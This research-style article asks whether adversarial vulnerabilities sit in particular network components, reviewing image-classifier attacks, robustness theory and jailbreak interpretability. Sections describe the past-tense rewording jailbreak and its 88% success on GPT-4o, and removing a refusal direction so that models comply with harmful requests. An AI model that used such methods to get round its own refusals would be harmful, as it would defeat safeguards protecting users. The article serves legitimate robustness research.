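# Are adversarial vulnerabilities localized or distributed in neural networks?

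## What would it mean for a vulnerability to have a location?

An adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone construct an input on which a neural network fails. Most research has focused on two kinds, adversarial examples and jailbreaks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a network gives a wrong output. The classic cases involve image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers disagree about where in the network these failures come from. Some think attacks work through a few identifiable parts, which a developer could in principle find and repair. Others think attacks exploit many small effects spread over the whole network.

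### An altered image and a reworded request

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. They worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved each value one small step in that direction. The step was .007 on the network's input scale, the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, and people cannot see the change. GoogLeNet labelled the altered copy a gibbon with high confidence (reviewed in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

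Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a sum. Suppose a unit multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size *m* and every input value moves by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × *m* × *n*. With 150,000 input values (roughly a 224 by 224 pixel colour image), an average weight of 0.01 and the step of 0.007, the total rises by 10.5, although the average input contributes only 0.00007. Restoring any one pixel would leave the shift almost intact. The calculation is exact for a purely linear model, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too.

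Jailbreaks look quite different. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, rewrote harmful requests in the past tense. As a harmless example, a model trained to guard magicians' secrets might decline "How do magicians saw a person in half?" but answer "How did magicians saw a person in half?" On GPT-4o, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants) rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% when the attacker could try twenty past-tense rewordings. The future tense worked less well. Adding past-tense examples to the training data of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, removed the past-tense weakness.

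Developers have since made jailbreaking harder, though more so for some models than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, though testers eventually broke every frontier model they tested. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and the cost of breaking a model differed more than a hundredfold between the easiest and the hardest.

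### What there is to point at

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers by which each layer multiplies what it receives. Running the network on an input produces activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next. A neuron is a single unit whose activation is one number.

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it; they read it and add to it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector after layer ℓ is

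$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the token itself, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is what the attention heads of layer *k* add, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is what that layer's neurons add. An attention head copies information from some token positions to others, while the neurons work on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, point to this additive form as one reason transformers lend themselves to dissection. Each term in the sum belongs to a component, a part that a researcher can single out and remove or replace while the rest keeps running. Layers, heads, neurons and individual weights all count as components.

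Single neurons are awkward units of analysis because one neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore speak more often of features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. They look for each feature as a direction, meaning a vector in activation space along which the property shows up more or less strongly. A network may store more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. This is called superposition, and some researchers suspect it is a cause of adversarial examples. A circuit is a small set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour. Directions and superposition are working hypotheses, and Barez and colleagues cite features that no single direction captures.

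Researchers test which of these parts matter by interfering with them. Ablation removes a component, direction or feature, for instance by setting its activation to zero. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another. With the two GoogLeNet images, one could copy the activations of a group of neurons from the panda run into the gibbon run; if the label went back to panda, those activations would be enough to undo the attack. Steering adds a chosen vector *v* to the activations, turning *h* into *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The most common vector in work on jailbreaks is the refusal direction, which researchers find by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones.

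Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply candidates for such experiments. An SAE is a separate model that approximates a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Its training penalises both reconstruction error and the total strength of the features it uses. Many of these features may have no causal role in the network, so each candidate still needs to be tested.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) compares ablation with neurology, where scans show which brain regions are active during a task and lesions show which regions the task requires. But an ablation is evidence of where an ability is located only if some other ability survives it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises an earlier claim to have found a core linguistic region in language models. Setting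 that region's weights to zero harmed performance across languages, but it might also have harmed the model's abilities in general.

### Five senses of "localized"

A vulnerability could be localized in a few input positions, a few layers, a few heads or neurons, a few directions in activation space, or a few weights. People use "localized" for all five, and a finding in one sense does not establish whether the vulnerability is localized in the others.

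The input is the easiest place to look for a location. The GoogLeNet attack changes every pixel, so it has no location in the image, but the past-tense attack changes only a word or two of the request.

Whether an effect is localized to certain layers can depend on the threshold the experimenter chooses. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies language models whose separate skills interfere with each other. It found an intervention that improved performance, then tested which layers the intervention needed. It counted the effect as localized if one third of the layers recovered at least half of the full gain and each of the other thirds recovered less than a quarter, and as distributed if no third reached half. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, the first third recovered 39.4 of 44.2 points, which met the criterion for localized. In a model with 7 billion weights and a fuller version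 of the intervention, the first, middle and last thirds recovered 43.7, 4.3 and 0.5 of 89.3 points. This result counts as distributed because the first third fell about a point short of half, although the later layers did almost nothing by themselves. About 40 points of the gain appeared only when the intervention covered all the layers.

Most people picture a faulty part of a network as an attention head or a neuron. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) looks for the attention heads that attacks disturb in toxicity classifiers (networks that flag abusive text) and suppresses those heads. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that a similar search for neurons is unlikely to succeed, because networks spread each concept over overlapping sets of neurons.

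Functions that share neurons can still be separated by direction. Suppose two functions use the same two neurons, with function A reading their sum and function B reading their difference. Deleting either neuron corrupts both functions, but deleting the "sum" direction destroys A and leaves B untouched. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found this arrangement in small recurrent networks that they had trained on eleven cognitive tasks. They looked for a double dissociation, in which removing one piece impairs only the first of two tasks and removing another piece impairs only the second. On their index of how cleanly two tasks separate, one type of network scored 0.00 when they removed neurons, 0.37 when they first rotated the activation space, and 0.47 when they allowed a more flexible linear map. So a function can involve every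 neuron and still occupy its own separable space. However, the two tasks have no computation in common, which favours separation. For large pretrained vision and language models, the evidence comes from retrieving similar images and sentences, not from disabling a behaviour.

A change can be localized to one direction or one layer and still be spread across many weights. Many components write into the residual stream, so permanently erasing one direction from it means altering every weight matrix that writes there. ROME, a method for changing a fact that a language model has learned, edits one matrix in one layer, but the edit generally changes every number in that matrix.

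Refusal shows how far the senses of location can diverge in a single behaviour. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) took one refusal direction in each of four language models. Removing that direction from the residual stream makes a model comply with harmful requests. The team then removed it only from the outputs of selected upstream attention and MLP blocks. Doing this in 28–48% of the blocks reproduced 88–101% of the effect, and within those blocks about half of the residual stream's dimensions sufficed. Removing the direction from only the remaining blocks had little effect on two models, with attack success rates of 1.6% and 3.3%, but the other two reached 17.8% and 34.6%. This suggests some redundancy, meaning that several components can each do part or all of the same job.

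Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is not diffuse. If we count directions, it is as localized as a behaviour can be, at least for the one direction they examined. However, the set of components they found includes a third of the candidates, which is a lot to call a location. A smaller set might exist, since their search guarantees only that the set it finds is sufficient.

### Where the attack acts, where the behaviour arises, where a repair works

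Even with a precise definition of "localized", the location of a vulnerability could mean any of three places: where the attack changes activations relative to an ordinary input, where the network computes the behaviour under attack (such as refusing or choosing a label), or where an intervention would best prevent the failure. These places can differ. For example, a jailbreak might disturb attention heads that process the request in early layers, while the model computes refusal in the middle layers and a developer best prevents the failure by training several layers at once.

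Different experiments address different parts of this question. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares a model's computation on clean and attacked inputs, which gives evidence about where the attack acts. Ablating the refusal direction gives evidence about how the model produces refusals, whether or not any attacker's prompt affects that direction. *When Skills Fail to Compose* notes that its labels describe the response to an intervention, and that calling the unmodified model's failure localized or distributed would take further evidence.

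In several careful tests, knowing where a network computes something did not show where to repair it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J had learned. They used a form of activation patching to estimate which layers carried each fact, then tried to overwrite the fact at various layers. The usual assumption predicts a positive correlation between how strongly a layer carries a fact and how well edits at that layer work. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default layer for ROME, and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the estimates of where each fact was carried raised this by 0.1 percentage points.

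*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for emotion in multimodal models. In one model, steering at the layer where the emotion was easiest to read did no better than adding a random vector. Steering several middle-to-late layers together had an effect about 26 times stronger.

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied an error with an unusually exact location, a single wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of an otherwise correct calculation. In all five model families they tested, the wrong sign emerged mostly in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting one direction from the residual stream flipped 13 of 14 held-out errors of one type in Llama-3.3-70B. In Phi-4, where the sign emerged just as late, the same intervention flipped almost none, because about fifteen layers wrote the sign redundantly and gave it a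 much larger lead over the alternative. The successful edits also broke correct answers that contained a minus, so they pushed the model away from minus signs in general rather than toward the correct sign.

None of these three studies involved an attacker. They show only that finding where a model computes something is weak evidence about where to fix it. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives a small example from research on defences. Protecting only the last token at the last layer, from which the model produces its next word, was ineffective. The defence improved substantially when it covered more positions and moved to earlier layers.

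### What each view predicts

If a vulnerability is localized, removing or adjusting a small set of parts should stop many attacks with little loss of performance on ordinary inputs. If it is distributed, either the attacks should still work after the removal, or the removal that stops them should also reduce that performance. A fair test therefore needs to measure attack success and ordinary performance before and after the removal, and compare the results with those from removing equally many parts at random. It also needs attacks that played no role in choosing the parts, ideally including adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or optimizes against the defence being tested.

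*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* reports that suppressing the vulnerable heads improved robustness, as the localized view predicts. It also reports gaps in fairness between demographic groups, so whether an intervention does "little harm" depends on which harms the experimenter measures.

Jailbreaks complicate the prediction because the part of the model that researchers can most easily find is often the safeguard itself. Removing the refusal direction, for example, disables refusal. If refusal does depend on one direction, that dependence may be the weakness, since an attack has only one thing to suppress. The sensible repair would then be to reinforce refusal or give it backups, whereas a localized flaw would call for removal.

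Redundancy makes evidence against localization harder to interpret. An attack that survives the removal of one component may be using a backup, and removing the backup too might stop it. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it describes. Partial results are therefore normal, and a defence that halves the attack success rate is consistent with either view until someone shows which components the remaining attacks use.

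Theories of adversarial examples leave open whether vulnerabilities are localized or distributed. Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, reviews five, which attribute adversarial examples to the features a network learns, the way it packs those features together, the geometry of its decision boundaries, insufficient regularization (constraints on what it learns in training), or the mathematics of very wide networks. Most of these theories describe the network as a whole, which fits the distributed view better, but Bereska also proposes finding specific brittle features and circuits and repairing them.

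A vulnerability might also fit neither view well. Each attack might depend on only a few parts of the network, but those parts might differ from attack to attack. Removing the parts found with one attack would then stop that attack almost completely but barely affect the next. An experimenter who tested only the first attack would report a localized vulnerability.

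## Do small distortions build up across the layers of an image classifier?

In the panda example, tiny changes to every pixel added up to a large shift in a linear unit's total. In general, a change of size ε in every input can shift the total by as much as

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on input *i*. The shift of 10.5 in that example used GoogLeNet's input scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead, the same step is 1/255, and 150,528 inputs with the same average weight of 0.01 give a shift of about 5.9.

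The shift is large because every sign matches. With random signs and weights of equal size, most of the contributions would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.015, almost 400 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast in training. An ordinary network for handwritten digits mislabelled 89.4% of attacked digits. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images reduced this to 86.2% at best, while training on attacked images with their correct labels, called adversarial training, reduced it to 17.9%.

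A classifier doesn't need many layers to be vulnerable to small distortions. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s using a single layer of weights, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) measured the distortion needed to make digit classifiers fail on every training image. The average distortion per pixel was 0.062 for a linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers. The extra layers made almost no difference, at least on this small task.

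Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, extended the comparison to large image classifiers. For small ε, the share of images that the main attacks turned into errors grew roughly in proportion to ε, in linear models and deep ones alike. Their explanation starts from the logits, the scores that a network gives to each label. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two highest logits, the smallest change that flips the label is approximately

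$$\hat{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{h_1 - h_2}{g}$$

where *g* is the rate at which the attack closes the gap. Many images have a small gap, so a small attack catches some of them and a slightly larger attack catches proportionately more. Cubuk and colleagues conclude that depth does not explain why adversarial examples are so common. That seems right about the shape of the curve, but *g* can still depend on what happens between the first layer and the last.

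### How far the linear argument holds

Many deep networks use ReLU units, which pass positive totals on and replace negative ones with zero. These networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one, but not across them all. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its attacked copy and found that it crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did. The paper presents this as a refutation of the linear explanation. But crossing a border matters only if the network's slope changes much there, and counting borders doesn't measure that change.

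Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, studied seven trained image encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector of features). They compared the output's actual movement with the movement predicted from the slope at the original image, and recorded the first point where its size or direction differed from the prediction by more than a 10% tolerance. Along random directions, the median departure came at 0.05 to 0.31 grey levels, where one grey level is the smallest step in an 8-bit image. It came sooner along the single most sensitive direction. By about one grey level, the output had typically moved less than a fifth as far as predicted.

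So a step as large as the one in the panda example probably takes a modern encoder outside its linear range, but the slope still gives the attacker a useful direction. Szymkowiak and colleagues also tested DeepFool, an attack that uses the slope to estimate where the nearest label boundary lies and steps just past it. If the network were linear, the first step would always change the label. It did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier, although it typically moved the relevant score by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. DeepFool takes more steps to cover the rest. The linear argument is therefore much better at explaining why a sensitive direction exists than at predicting how far the output will move along it.

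The same team trained classifiers with 8 to 218 layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Before training, the departure point fell in inverse proportion to depth, as expected if each layer contributed a little curvature. After training, it was nearly the same at every depth, so any buildup in a trained network doesn't depend simply on the number of layers.

### The product of stretching factors

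Szegedy and colleagues proposed a way to follow a distortion through the network. The Lipschitz constant of layer *k*, written $L_k$, is the largest factor by which that layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a layer of ReLU units, the largest singular value of the weight matrix (the most the matrix can lengthen any vector) gives an upper limit on it. If an attack changes the image by *r*, the change in the final output has length at most

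$$L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_K \times \lVert r \rVert$$

They calculated these limits for AlexNet, an early image classifier with eight layers of weights. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. *Parseval Networks* (2017), which proposes a defence based on keeping the limits small, notes that the product can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Because the factors multiply, each layer's share of the total can be measured by logarithms, which add. By this measure, AlexNet's most stretching layer accounts for 18% of the total, compared with 12.5% if all eight layers contributed equally. That is a fairly even spread, but the factors are upper limits, and an attack reaches the combined limit only if the change leaving each layer points exactly in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues likewise caution that a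 small product rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that any exist. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies the idea to records of network traffic, treats any layer with a factor above 1 as one that amplifies the attack, although the inequality shows only that the layer could amplify it.

Even an exact measurement of how much a network amplifies a small input change would not show which layers are responsible. The total amplification is about 38 if twenty layers each stretch the change by a factor of 1.2, or if one layer stretches it by 38 and the other nineteen leave its size unchanged. Preventing the stretching in that one layer would remove all of the growth, whereas doing the same to any one of the twenty equal layers would reduce the total only from 38 to 32.

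### Does one step do most of the stretching?

Telling these cases apart requires measurements inside the network. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared each clean image with an altered copy at seven or eight successive stages. Let $d_k$ be the squared distance between the two sets of activations at stage *k*, divided by the number of activations there. Leaving aside a small constant that keeps the denominator away from zero, the amplification from one stage to the next is

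$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

and the concentration is the largest amplification divided by the sum of all of them.

The experiments covered four networks from the ResNet and VGG families on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and ImageNet with 1,000. The benign reference for each step was set three standard deviations above its mean amplification under random crops, mirror flips and random noise. Across the twelve combinations of network and dataset, at least one step exceeded its reference in 87.5% of attacked pairs and 3.6% of benign pairs. On average, the step with the largest amplification accounted for 70% of the summed amplification, compared with 12.5% to 14% under an even split.

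The first comparison is less informative about location than it looks. The product of the amplifications is the final change divided by the initial one. A successful attack turns a tiny change to the pixels into a change of label, so the change has to grow a great deal somewhere, whereas a mirror flip starts with a large change and has much less room to grow. A moderate excess at several steps could also push one of them over its reference. No step exceeded its reference in 24% of images altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack or in 20% of those altered by AutoAttack, two methods that search more extensively than the one-step panda attack.

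The concentration figure bears more directly on the question, but it adds the steps' squared amplifications, even though their effects multiply. Suppose one step has a squared amplification of 50 and nineteen others have 1.44 each, meaning that each of the nineteen stretches distances by a factor of 1.2. The large step accounts for 65% of the sum but only 36% of the logarithmic growth. If it stopped amplifying the change, the other nineteen would still stretch it about 32-fold. A network with eight steps, like Yun and colleagues' ResNets, could reach a concentration of 70% in very different ways. Seven steps might leave the size of the change as it was, so that the eighth accounted for all the growth. Alternatively, seven might each double the distance while the eighth multiplied it by eight, and the eighth would then account for 30% of the logarithmic growth.

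The growth measured at each layer also depends on the scale of the activations. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights and biases by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any output. The measured growth then rises tenfold at the first layer and falls tenfold at the next. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they disturbed hidden activations during training. In networks whose activations had no upper limit, the activations grew very large, which made the disturbance small by comparison.

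Dividing by the number of activations causes a similar shift. A standard ResNet-18 passes 512 numbers to its final layer, which outputs one logit per class. If the squared distance stayed the same across that layer, $A_k$ would be 51 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, 5 with a hundred classes and 0.5 with a thousand. Yun and colleagues found that the final step was most often the largest in all four CIFAR-10 networks and in none of the other eight.

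| Networks | Share held by the largest step | Where the largest step usually fell |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and -34 | 90%, 76% | final features to logits |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 and -13 | 67%, 63% | final features to logits |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 and -34 | 60%, 51% | third to fourth block |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 and -13 | 80%, 78% | fourth to fifth block |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 and -34 | 76%, 71% | third to fourth block |
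| ImageNet, VGG-11 and -13 | 53%, 78% | input to first block |

The pattern for CIFAR-10 may be real, but the choice of units alone would tend to produce it. The reference test avoids both problems by comparing each step's growth with benign growth at the same step. The concentration figure doesn't include this comparison, and Yun and colleagues report it only for attacked pairs. Without a benign figure, it is unclear whether 70% is characteristic of attacks or whether a flipped or noisy image would score about the same. A better measure would divide each step's growth by its typical benign growth and then compare logarithms.

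The table shows that the location of the largest step varies. The same VGG networks have it near the end on CIFAR-100 and at the very beginning on ImageNet. Yun and colleagues, who use the pattern as the basis for a detector, call it a hypothesis that depends on the setting. A developer could not use the location found in one classifier to decide where to repair another.

In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks*, Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues (2023) made heatmaps of the image regions that mattered to each layer of VGG-16. They compared the heatmaps for attacked images with those for images carrying random noise of similar size. Attacks disturbed the heatmaps more in deeper layers, and most at the first layers of the fourth and fifth blocks. They called a layer "compromised" if its heatmap changed more than the median change under noise, but half of the noisy images would also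 exceed that threshold. Some attacks succeeded without compromising any layer, so this measure misses at least part of what makes attacks succeed.

Szymkowiak and colleagues repeated their test at successive depths, using random changes instead of attacks. In three of the encoders, the squared movement exceeded twice the linear prediction only in the last layers. In an adversarially trained encoder, it exceeded the prediction at every depth after the first few operations, and by more in deeper layers. The test measures growth relative to what the slope predicts, so it complements the stretching factors but cannot replace them.

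### Why retraining points to the early layers

Experiments that change the network give a different answer. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided ResNet and VGG classifiers into six modules. They took an ordinarily trained network, reset the modules before or after a chosen point, and retrained only those modules on attacked images. The network became robust when they retrained the early modules, but not when they retrained only the later ones.

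They also ran the experiment in reverse, starting with an adversarially trained network and retraining its first two modules in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10 this destroyed the network's robustness but barely changed its accuracy on clean images. Adversarially trained later layers were therefore not enough to make the network robust, just as ordinary later layers had not prevented robustness in the first experiment. The number of retrained weights doesn't explain these results, because most of a network's weights are in the later modules.

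The "early" layers span a good deal of the network. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut between early and later layers through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer brought the largest gain, but further gains accumulated until about the seventh. They found no single layer that accounted for the effect. On ImageNet, where they could test only a ResNet-50 with a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training, the middle modules also mattered. The weakness is therefore roughly localized by depth, but where it lies depends on the task.

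A year earlier, in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) tried to measure each layer's contribution without retraining the classifier. For every layer, they trained a generator, a second network that turns the layer's activations back into a natural-looking image while keeping whatever the classifier uses to choose its label. They then gave that image to the classifier. If the classifier still labels the image generated from an attacked image of a 7 as a 7, the attack has not yet taken effect by that layer. They defined each layer's vulnerability as the further drop in accuracy that appears at that layer.

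In a seven-layer digit classifier, accuracy fell by 47.4 percentage points at the first layer, 26.3 at the second, 4.7 at the third and 11.7 at the fourth, and by the end it was down to 3.5%. After adversarial training, accuracy was still 95.1% at the first layer and 89.5% at the last. The generated images resembled the wrong digit more closely with each layer. In a network that classified faces by gender, attacks first altered eyes and noses, then hair and background in deeper layers.

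These percentages may make the damage appear in earlier layers than it actually does, for two reasons. The generator is also a neural network, so the attacked activations may mislead it as easily as they mislead the classifier. It also has to produce a natural-looking image, so it may turn a slightly disturbed 7 into a clean 3. The results agree with Siddiqui and Breuel's, but the exact division between layers deserves little weight.

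A distortion can start in an early layer and grow mostly in a late one, in which case retraining the early layer can still stop the attack. Suppose an attack produces a change of size 0.1 in the first layer, the middle layers pass it on unaltered, and the last layer multiplies it by 38, to 3.8. A measurement of growth would attribute all the growth after the first layer to the last layer. If retraining makes the first layer ignore the faint pattern that the attack uses, so that the change there is only 0.001, the last layer still multiplies it by 38, but the output changes by only 0.038, which is probably too little to change the label.

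Retraining the last layer instead would mean reducing how much it stretches small differences between features. But it may need that stretching to separate real classes with similar features. If so, the network would lose accuracy on ordinary images. The last layer also can't easily filter out the attack, because it receives only the features that earlier layers computed. Siddiqui and Breuel found that attacked and clean images already produced noticeably different activations after the first block of a ResNet-50, and that the two sets hardly overlapped after the fourth. This is consistent with a distortion that enters early and becomes more pronounced later, but the maps they used to display the activations distort distances, so they can't show how much each block added.

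The example also suggests a test, which is to retrain the early layers of a classifier as Siddiqui and Breuel did and measure the distortion's growth at every step before and after, relative to benign images. If the attacks failed but the later layers stretched as much as before, the original early layers had let in a distortion that the later ones only enlarged. If growth in the later layers also fell, even though their weights had not changed, the old attacks must have pushed activations in directions that those layers stretch unusually far, perhaps because overlapping features interfere there. Retraining would then have worked by preventing the attacks from pushing activations in those directions, and the weakness would depend on the early and late layers together.

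## Do adversarial examples depend on any particular component?

Retraining a classifier's early layers can make it robust even if those layers contain no faulty part. Several theories of adversarial examples imply that no such part exists, because the weakness comes from how the whole network represents its input. They variously attribute it to high-dimensional functions in general, fragile patterns in the data, a residue that training leaves in every neuron, or superposition. If any of these theories is right, deleting a few neurons would be unlikely to help. They differ on whether the weakness might still occupy a few directions and on what trade-offs a repair would involve.

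### Networks that have learned nothing

Consider a linear function with random weights. Its input *x* has *d* values of about size 1, so the length of *x*, written |*x*|, is about √*d*. Each weight is about 1/√*d*. The products of weights and inputs have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves an output of about size 1. An attacker who moves the input a distance of 1 along the weights, where every sign matches, also changes the output by about 1. The distance needed to flip the output's sign is therefore of order

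$$\frac{|x|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image, √*d* is 388, so the attack has to change the image by only about 0.26% of its length as a vector. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and are typically about 0.5, the average change is 0.0013 per value, a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit file.

Deep networks with random weights behave in much the same way. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) considers fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers and a single output, whose sign is the label. It proves that, for any nonzero input, a step along the gradient (the direction in which the output changes fastest) very probably flips the sign. The step's length is at most a constant times |*x*|/√*d*, although the constant grows exponentially with the number of layers. The linear argument carries over because the output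 is not too large, the slope is not too small, and the slope hardly changes over the length of the step.

The theorem assumes that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. The narrowest layers control how the slope can vary. They are the closest thing in the proof to a special component, and only their width matters. Bartlett and colleagues showed that depth matters too, since a random network whose number of layers grows fast enough with *d* computes almost the same output for every input and so has no adversarial examples.

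Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limits on width and allowed almost any activation function, the rule by which a neuron turns its total into an output. Their calculation for two-layer networks also shows how much each neuron contributes. Apart from a small part along the input itself, the gradient is a random vector whose squared length is approximately

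$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} (a_i s_i)^2$$

where *m* is the number of hidden neurons, $a_i$ is the weight that neuron *i* has in the output, and $s_i$ is how strongly that neuron responds to a change in its total. Each neuron adds one term, and the terms have the same average size. In a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, deleting one typically lowers the sum by about 0.01%. Deleting a random half doesn't help either, because the remaining half is itself a random two-layer network, to which the theorem still applies.

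Many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved a similar result for random convolutional networks. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step flips the sign of the output. If most input values are not close to zero, the distance is again of order |*x*|/√*d*, which is essentially the smallest possible. An earlier proof for convolutional networks gave a larger distance and no way to find the examples. The new proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but not its smoothed variants. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result also holds for ReLU.

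A network can therefore have adversarial examples without any learned circuit. But the theorems apply to networks before training, when their outputs are not yet right or wrong, and training can remove much of the weakness, as adversarial training shows. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that certain trained two-layer networks are fragile, but it covers only training sets of up to about √*d* examples, or 388 images in the case above.

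Random weights also fail to explain transfer, in which an image altered to fool one network often fools another that was trained separately. Two independently drawn random networks have almost unrelated gradients, with a typical cosine similarity of about 1/√*d*, or 0.0026 for the image above, so an attack on one would barely affect the other. Transfer must come from something that training puts into both networks.

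### Fragile patterns that help

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the common factor is the data. Let *f*(*x*) be a number that measures some pattern in an image, and let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The pattern is useful for classification if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

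$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

Some patterns may be useful without being robust. For example, a texture might be slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, but so faint that a tiny change to the pixels reverses it. Training for accuracy alone still rewards a network for using the texture.

Ilyas and colleagues built a deliberately mislabelled training set. They altered each image slightly until a trained classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the altered image under that label, so a picture of a dog might be stored as a cat. They then trained a new network on these images. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, but the network labelled unaltered photographs far better than chance. When the wrong labels are random, the visible dog doesn't help the network predict the label "cat", so the alteration must contain something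 that real photographs of cats also contain.

The experiment is strong evidence that attacks on trained classifiers move images along informative directions. It doesn't show that those directions form a separate set of fragile patterns, because a linear classifier would produce the same result, and its single weight vector *w* makes it both accurate and fragile. Suppose an attacker pushes each image *x* a distance τ along *w* toward a random label *t*, which is +1 or −1. The altered image is *x* + *t*τ*w*/|*w*|. If we multiply each altered image by its new label and average, the original images cancel, leaving τ*w*/|*w*|. A new linear classifier trained on the altered images and their new labels would therefore recover *w* and label ordinary images correctly.

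The theory also doesn't specify where the network stores a fragile pattern, which could be in one neuron or in thousands. It predicts that deleting fragile patterns should somewhat reduce accuracy on ordinary images, since these patterns help with classification.

### A residue in every neuron

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, traced fragility to the weights themselves. They assumed that each image is a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise:

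$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j M_j + \text{noise}$$

The patterns $M_j$ are at right angles to each other, and only about *k* of the strengths $z_j$ are nonzero in any one image. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths, $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$, in which all the patterns matter about equally. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that if a two-layer ReLU network learns this task by gradient descent, many of its neurons end up with weights that look, up to constants, like

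$$w_i \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \neq j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}$$

The first term makes the neuron detect one pattern. The sum is a "dense mixture", a faint trace of all the others.

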